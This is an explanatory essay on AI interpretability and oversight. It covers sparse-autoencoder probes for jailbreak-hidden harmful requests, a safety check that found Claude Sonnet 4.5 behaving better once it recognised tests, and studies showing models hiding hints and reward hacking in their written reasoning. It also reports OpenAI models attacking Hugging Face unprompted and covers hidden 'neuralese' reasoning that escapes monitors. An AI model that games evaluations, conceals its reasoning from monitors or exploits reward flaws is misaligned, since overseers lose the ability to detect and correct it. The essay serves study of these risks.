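A team at Google DeepMind had already become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders. According to an earlier progress update, its two main goals had been to study the basic science of sparse autoencoders and to apply them to larger models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of testing the technique on a practical task.

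The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights, to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. To make the task difficult, the researchers hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. They trained on 4,046 examples and held out 3,850 others that used different sources, jailbreaks and disguises.

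For comparison they used a linear probe. This is the same kind of model as logistic regression, but its inputs are the thousands of numbers in an activation instead of facts such as age or income. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They thought that a detector restricted to a few meaningful features would do better on new kinds of prompt, and they found the reverse:

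| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One feature from the autoencoder | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The gap arose partly because the autoencoder discarded useful information. Using its reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered a probe's performance by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on new ones.

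The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless examples, which they noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also reveal poor data and misleading patterns.

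Harmful intent may not correspond to a small set of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have performed poorly. One task can't settle whether the technique is useful in general, and Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had reported similar disappointments, and Smith and colleagues were worried that clear successes were so rare. They lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders but kept the technique for exploring unexplained behaviour.

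The winning detector also provided little understanding. An engineer can use a linear probe to learn that a request is probably harmful, but cannot read the reason from the probe's thousands of weights.

### The argument that the whole approach is mistaken

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists do not track every molecule, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that anyone could compress an advanced model's terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If someone could, they argued, a much simpler model could probably do the same work. They quoted a similar remark Hinton made in 2018 about recognising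 pedestrians.

They added that a summary leaves out rare cases first, and rare cases are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against relying on a general description of a model, but a weaker one against investigating a particular answer, as in the Dallas experiment, which did not require a summary of the rest of the network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited the field's track record. In one project, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled a single task, but their explanation fitted less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the returns after more than a decade of research were "roughly nonexistent". However, their list of failures includes saliency maps, and Olah had coined a new term to distance his work from those. A technique that helps researchers find errors in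 their data has also produced some return, even if other methods can do the same with fewer resources.

They still wanted researchers to work on the inside of the model, and recommended representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks had helped to develop this approach, so he had a stake in the comparison. They disagreed with Anthropic mostly about the level at which to study a network and how many resources to devote to the finest details.

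### The turn to practical goals

By the end of 2025 Neel Nanda, the best-known interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, largely agreed that full understanding of models was out of reach. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead. Around the start of December, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on specific safety problems, trying the simplest methods first.

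The team admitted that it had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. It now wanted every project to include a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for a future one. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and their colleagues try to discover it. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

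This is close to the standard LeCun proposed in 2017, that people should judge a method by how well it performs. But Nanda's team still wanted access to a model's internals, because it did not think behaviour alone was enough. It also did not dismiss the older aim, which it called "one bet among several".

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand models fully. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argued that future models will differ from present ones, and that a safety technique is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

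As evidence, Gao cited a large reduction in the size of circuits. In 2022 researchers had explained a simple language task using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. With a newer method, OpenAI explained tasks of roughly similar difficulty using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models to have few connections, not by explaining existing ones. Gao conceded that every available technique scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He hoped, among other things, for an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI had released in 2018.

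One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, since nobody can be certain about one part of a network without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments misleading. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that practical methods have a built-in limit. If developers use a warning signal to guide training, the resulting model may no longer trigger the signal but still have the fault.

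The new direction also drew complaints. One researcher, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, said that science often advances through curiosity and that Newton could not have planned the uses of mechanics. He felt that much of the safety field had "given up" on solving the main problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that once interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on the same measure, researchers will keep whatever improves the measure, whether or not they understand the model any better.

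The two camps may want different things, as did the researchers whose papers Lipton reviewed in 2016. An engineer who needs a filter for harmful requests next month should probably use a linear probe. Someone who wants strong assurance that a much more capable model has no hidden aims would need the kind of understanding Gao describes, and nobody has shown how to get it for a model of that size.

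### What the laboratories did before a release

Anthropic used interpretability in a safety check before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour (harmful conduct its developers did not intend) on the company's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind, the score was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

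Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken a model's internal signal that it was being tested. In the simplest version of steering, researchers record activations for two prompts that differ in the property they care about, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one from the other to get a direction d. While the model runs, they replace each activation x at a chosen layer with x − αd, where α sets the strength of the change. When the team weakened the test signal, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

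The number is a rate on Anthropic's tests, not in everyday use, and steering removed only part of the model's awareness. Steering can also have side effects, so researchers have to check that the bad behaviour was there before they intervened. But the case confirms the main reason for looking inside models, because behavioural testing had produced a falsely reassuring result and changing the model's internals exposed the error.

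Researchers could steer the model's awareness of tests without explaining how the model worked. The best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of research. Google DeepMind cites the episode as proof that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. Defenders of more ambitious interpretability research could reply that awareness of tests may be better hidden in the next model, where one pair of prompts would not capture it.

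Anthropic then released the model. Five months earlier, Amodei had written that people outside the field were right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own systems. He expected far more powerful systems soon, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But he did not propose that laboratories wait to sell a model until they could explain it. He expected scans to become an important part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, but a company can scan a model and still release it without fully understanding it.

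Judged by staffing, the laboratories' commitment to interpretability fell somewhere between what they said and what they released. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The Dallas experiment appeared in a paper with 27 authors, which suggests a substantial team at Anthropic. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach across the field. Amodei still complained that interpretability received less attention than the constant stream of new models, and said Google DeepMind and OpenAI in particular should put more resources into it.

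These researchers built careers on studying opacity, and their employers paid for the work when no law required it, which is stronger evidence of concern than an answer on a questionnaire. But the laboratories pursued understanding alongside more capable models, and Sonnet 4.5 went on sale when its makers could explain only fragments of what it did. Nanda's team recommends trying simple methods first, including reading the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, which requires no access to the model's internals.

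## The appeal to keep models' written reasoning readable

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Developers first asked models to reason step by step because this improved the answers. From 2024 they trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, to reason at length in writing before answering or acting. Much of this text is readable English, so developers could also partly see how a model reached its answers. In July 2025, researchers from competing laboratories jointly asked developers to take care not to lose this ability.

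### Why a model needs to write things down

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. A lower layer can use a result from a higher one only if the model writes that result into the text, which enters at the bottom of the stack for the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to the working people write down for a hard maths problem.

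Suppose one pass through a model's layers can carry out only four steps, and a problem takes twelve. The model does four steps and writes down the result, does four more and writes again, then does the last four and gives its answer. A reader sees the two intermediate results but not the steps that led to them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, bases its argument on this limit. On sufficiently hard tasks, a model with the standard design has to use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually read that chain of thought because the model learned to write from human text. On easier tasks the model doesn't have to write its reasoning down, though it often does.

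Models' written reasoning was not made readable as a safety measure, and the summary of a talk by Korbak (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, reads "We got lucky." In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company recognized this luck early and hid o1-preview's reasoning from users to protect it. In his account, if customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to train it to look respectable, and it might then stop showing what the model was doing. Lipton had given a similar warning about explanations in 2016.

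Hiding the text also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Pachocki calls this a secondary reason, though outsiders have only his word for that. OpenAI kept the reasoning readable for its own researchers by hiding it from everyone else, which made the product more opaque.

### What the 2025 paper asked for

The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. Another six came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and most of the rest from safety organisations. Both Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, signed it. Four other experts endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company.

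Korbak and colleagues asked the developers of the most capable models to do three things:

- develop good tests of monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour;
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models;
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The paper is carefully worded. It calls the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning "fragile" and says that monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour. It says a developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with a design that can't be monitored, and might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a much better-behaved model. It makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. The paper also warns that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not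 strong evidence that a model is safe, since harmful reasoning may take place where nobody can read it.

Such broad agreement among competitors is unusual, and several signatories, including Pachocki, were senior enough to influence what their companies built. But the paper didn't commit anyone to give up a more capable model, and its authors spoke for themselves, not their employers. Many of them already worked on safety, so their signatures are weak evidence of what engineers who make models faster and cheaper thought. Hinton's endorsement doesn't show that he changed his mind, because he had objected in 2018 to regulators demanding explanations, while the paper made a voluntary recommendation to researchers.

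### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. It differs from LIME or SHAP explanations because the model writes it before the answer and may use it to reach that answer. Researchers have therefore tested both whether the text leaves out something that influenced the answer and whether the answer depends on the text.

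Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with worked examples. In one version, the correct answer in every example was (A), and in another, the person asking suggested an answer. These cues pulled the models towards wrong answers, and accuracy on 13 kinds of reasoning task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models hardly ever mentioned the cues and instead wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, much as Norvig had said people do.

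That same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. Often the answer didn't change, which suggests that the model had not needed the text. According to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, the reasoning was more faithful when the model was smaller or the task was harder.

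In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had been trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the test environments its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

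The rates vary greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A figure such as 39% therefore describes a model on one set of questions and would be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without the planted hints that a sceptic could call artificial. One sign of it is a model answering yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

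These results should discourage anyone who wants the chain of thought to serve as a complete explanation, of the kind a rejected borrower might ask for. They weaken the position paper's argument less. Korbak and colleagues cite Turpin's and Anthropic's studies and accept that the text is incomplete. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model must write out from reasoning it merely tends to write out. They think the worst harms, such as sabotage that a model has to plan and conceal, will probably require long reasoning, but they acknowledge that this is a guess.

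Some practical evidence supports the more modest claim. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. However, the investigators read the reasoning after the attack, which it had not prevented.

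### How developers could lose the view

Training could make the text less informative. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing in the reward directly favours reasoning in good English, and with enough training the text may become unreadable. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may improve the text without changing the model's behaviour. Even a reward for the final answer can have this effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning.

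A new design could let models reason without writing out their steps. Researchers have built models that carry intermediate results forward as lists of numbers, an approach called latent reasoning or "neuralese". A related technique, recurrent depth, sends the numbers through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. In the invented example, a model that repeats its layers three times could do all twelve steps in one pass, and the reader would see only the answer. The technique is attractive because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more.

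Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how many sequential steps a model's design allows between readable pieces of text. Developers could calculate this before training, when the design is still easy to change, but they could not use it to predict how readable the text will be.

Ordinary progress has a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling its written reasoning. The researchers admit that these measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude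 that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A laboratory could therefore keep the standard design, leave the reasoning alone during training and still lose much of its ability to monitor the model.

### What the laboratories did

OpenAI has the fullest public record. In December 2025 it published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which found that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The paper also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to answer. In March 2026 the company reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at altering their reasoning on request. It also repeated its commitment not to train the reasoning of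 its most capable models directly, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

The company disclosed that it had broken its rule by accidentally grading the reasoning of some models during training. It concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing. The reviewer said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

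The other laboratories' positions are less clear. In the same 2025 talk, Korbak welcomed the discussion of monitorability that had begun to appear in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, suggested that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that such arguments are "simply one consideration among many". According to draganover's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning.

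Some researchers now doubt that the best way to keep models' written reasoning readable is to avoid training it directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. Nobody yet knows how well the gains would persist through further training.

### The dispute over Astra

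In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) quoted the 2025 position paper against the technique. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

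Pachocki did not deny the report. He replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and had limited the technique, so that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the invented example, doubling the depth from four steps to eight would leave the reader with one intermediate result instead of two. This is a real loss, but the model would still have to write out the remaining result. He also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and OpenAI later argued the same in its November study.

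Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the position paper, as Constantin (2026) noted of Pachocki in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Its signatories asked developers to test monitorability and publish the results, but they set no red line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The critics defended a stricter norm than the signatories had agreed on, namely that no company should trade readability for performance at all. The request to report has gained some official force in Europe, where, Constantin writes, the EU's code of practice turns it into a filing to the AI Office.

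Prominent researchers rarely say outright that readable reasoning isn't worth a loss in performance. The view shows up more in choices and priorities. Recurrent depth saves computing power at a time when business customers complain about the cost of the best models. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, an article for people who build such systems, Raschka (2026) opens with Astra's performance, calling it probably the best model he has used, and then asks whether the looped design has anything to do with hidden reasoning. By contrast, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

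### The same choice as in 2017?

A developer who accepts less readable reasoning in return for a cheaper or more capable model makes much the same choice as LeCun, who preferred well-tested predictions to interpretability. But in 2017 a company that wanted to understand its neural network had to replace it or fund research that might not work. A company with a reasoning model already has a readable record, and has to decide how much extra expense or lost capability to accept to keep it.

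Written reasoning can also expose faults in the tests. Korbak and colleagues note that developers who read it have found models answering from memory, software bugs that spoiled the results, and models whose reasoning identified the situation as a test. A laboratory that stops keeping this reasoning readable therefore weakens the testing that was supposed to make understanding the model unnecessary. Caruana had made a similar case for readable models, and his was stronger in one respect, because the weight for asthma in a logistic regression is part of the calculation, whereas a chain of thought may leave out whatever decided the answer.

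Pachocki thinks some slowing may be necessary, whereas LeCun had worried about slowing innovation. In the essay he published within days of Astra's system card, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

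## What surveys of AI researchers show about opacity and safety

The people who argued over Astra are a small and unusually outspoken part of the field. Two surveys of thousands of other researchers give very different impressions of how much the field worries about opacity and safety. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, ran the first in October 2023. A team at University College London (UCL) ran the second in the summer of 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1-preview, so neither survey can show what researchers think of models trained to reason at length in writing.

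### Who took part

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and a journal version followed in October 2025. They invited people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. They offered participants $50, after a trial showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views on the subject.

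*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL survey, which drew on a wider population. It sampled researchers who wrote AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Some develop AI methods, while others apply AI in another science or study it as social scientists. UCL did not pay respondents. About 77% of the final sample worked at universities or research organisations, so engineers at frontier laboratories can have had little influence on the results.

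| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| People who started | 2,778 | 7,595 |
| People who finished | About 2,640 | 5,318 |
| Finished, as a share of invitations | 14% | 5.3% |

The published response rates, 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL, count people who started the survey, including those who did not finish. UCL analysed replies from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those it invited, because it kept only completed surveys from people who had confirmed their consent. In calculating its rate, AI Impacts left out 1,607 email addresses that did not work, whereas UCL counted everyone on its mailing list.

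Most researchers therefore answered neither survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that nonresponse had distorted their results and found no large distortion. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their respondents were more interested in such questions than the field as a whole.

### Whether users will know a system's reasons

AI Impacts asked 912 of its respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. It defined true reasons as a correct explanation of the system's internal decision-making that humans can understand. Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know these reasons. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 40% chance.

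About 650 respondents were asked a similar question, about whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was "even chance", or 40% to 60%. This question set a lower bar, since a single trustworthy system would be enough, and that may explain the more hopeful answer. In the same set of questions, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same about systems frequently surprising people.

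Tests of written reasoning, such as those with planted hints, have so far supported the majority's forecast for 2028. But researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Grace and colleagues asked half of one group for the year in which machines would probably outperform people at every task, and the other half for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first half's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second half's implied an even chance within 34.

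Researchers who answered "unlikely" were also not necessarily worried. One who agreed with LeCun could have given that answer and seen no problem, provided that developers tested the systems thoroughly. AI Impacts first asked the two questions in 2023, so the answers can't show whether researchers had become more or less hopeful about explanation.

### Support for safety research

The survey's best evidence of change comes from its questions about safety research, which it has included since 2016. It defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Its first example is making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

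The figure was 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that number and compares it with 68% in its own, separate survey of machine learning researchers. That survey described safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so some of the difference may come from the wording. By 2022 AI Impacts' figure was slightly below 70%. Most of the increase therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the figure rose little during the intense public debate of the following year.

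Researchers apparently came to support safety research without becoming more pessimistic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do everything people can would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median in 2023 was also 5%. Answers to the question about research priorities may understate the growth in support, because respondents judged whether safety deserved more attention than it was receiving at the time. If society did more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, a researcher who still answered "more" wanted a higher level than in 2016.

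It is much harder to tell how many of the 70% wanted more interpretability research, because the definition also covered research on existential risk, mathematical verification and public policy. Someone who cared only about policy would have given the same answer as someone who wanted to understand neural networks. AI Impacts added an example about bias for some respondents, and it made no significant difference. This suggests that people were reacting to the general idea of safety rather than to the items on the list.

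Respondents were less enthusiastic about the alignment problem. AI Impacts described it by summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will carry out people's instructions literally, even when the result is not what they wanted. About 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, perhaps because they thought it was too difficult to make progress on or too early to try. Data scientists had shown a similar gap between values and practice in the 2018 Kaggle survey.

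Many researchers also thought that other people's fears were poorly informed. Of the 671 who answered a question about this, 10.7% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and another 44% did so to a large extent. A researcher can think that the public misunderstands AI and still support safety research, believing that AI carries risks experts should study.

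Some researchers may know less about the arguments on AI safety than they think. In the 2021 survey, researchers rated their own familiarity with the subject as moderate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

### What researchers name without a list

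UCL instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. The research team sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
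| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Black boxes | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 140 respondents mentioned black boxes and about 125 mentioned existential risk. More respondents named the public's failure to understand AI than their own field's failure to understand its models. But concerns were spread so widely that the average category received under 3%, which put opacity slightly above average.

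One respondent in the black-box category wrote, "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." This resembles Rahimi's complaint about methods that nobody can explain as much as it resembles Caruana's about what a particular model has learned. The UCL team grouped explainability, interpretability, transparency and black boxes in one category, but had separate categories for whether experts truly understand AI (1.6%) and for secrecy about how companies develop and use models (0.6%). The three categories total at most 6.0%, since the same answer can count in more than one.

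The table also separates existential risk from alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together, these five categories come to at most 12.0%, which is more than any single category in the table. Combining related categories would raise the totals for other worries too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so how people use AI would still come first.

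Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she first tried automated methods to sort the answers into categories, but found that reading them captured more of their range. She did most of the team's sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the result. She also warns that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

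Respondents' main worries varied considerably with whether they thought artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. About half of the UCL sample agreed that it was, and a quarter disagreed. Around 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Hype was the greatest worry for 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed.

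### Why the two kinds of question disagree

UCL also gave its respondents a list of possible harms and let them choose as many as they wanted. Tech Brew (2025) reports figures far higher than those for the open question, though the two sets of categories only roughly correspond.

| Worry | Chose it from the list | Named it as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Misuse of personal data | 65% | 4.0% |
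| Cybercrime | 59% | About 2% |

These are largely the same people, so the gap need not mean that one sample was more worried than the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 researchers each have ten serious worries about AI, and that 80 of them include opacity among the ten. If opacity is as likely as each of the other nine to come first, 80 researchers would correctly select it from a list of worries, but only about eight would name it when asked an open question about their greatest worry.

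A list also reminds people of things they would not have thought of, and ticking another box takes no effort. An open question instead favours topics that are in the news or easy to put in a few words, and researchers who work with neural networks every day may no longer think to mention that the networks are opaque. The open question is therefore better evidence of what researchers think of first than of what they would support if someone raised it.

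AI Impacts used a list and got much the same result as UCL. It asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information again came first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The surveys seem to differ most on human extinction, where AI Impacts asked for a probability. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher could give that answer and still tell UCL that people already misusing AI worried them most.

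Many researchers are also both hopeful and worried about AI. In UCL's sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks. In AI Impacts' survey, nearly half of those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a third survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Such people can sound alarmed or enthusiastic depending on whether a survey asks about risks or benefits.

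### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way AI Impacts framed its survey undermines the findings. They object that the survey treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their view, such questions reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how much their views differ, and leave no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk.

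Some of this criticism is too harsh. Grace and colleagues report wide disagreement on almost every question, and they warn that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. They also asked about ten scenarios other than the one that concerned people most. These included bias and inequality, which UCL's respondents also raised.

AI Impacts responds to the complaint about extinction in the *FAQ* on its methods. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey considered outcomes that severe in two separate questions, and the organisation used four wordings in all. The median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth, so a single badly phrased question is unlikely to have produced the result.

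But all four wordings ask for a percentage, and that format may affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower figures when they saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities and might be less easily swayed, but the 5% figure is still not a measurement of the danger.

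The UCL paper describes its 3% figure as a "corrective" to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term risks, and concludes that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". The answers show only that few researchers put extinction first when asked for one worry. They don't show that researchers consider it negligible, because the survey didn't ask how likely or serious they thought it was.

### Researchers and the public on explanation

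UCL took its main question on opacity from a British public survey, the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The survey's designers told respondents that many AI systems are meant to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain those decisions. Respondents then chose the statement closest to their own view.

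| View | Share of the British public |
|---|---|
| Accuracy matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Explain some decisions, even at a cost in accuracy | 26% |
| Explain every decision, even at a cost in accuracy | 22% |
| Leave decisions to humans who can explain them | 31% |

AI researchers were on average less concerned than the public about explanation. This is one of the main findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the survey. The surveyed researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

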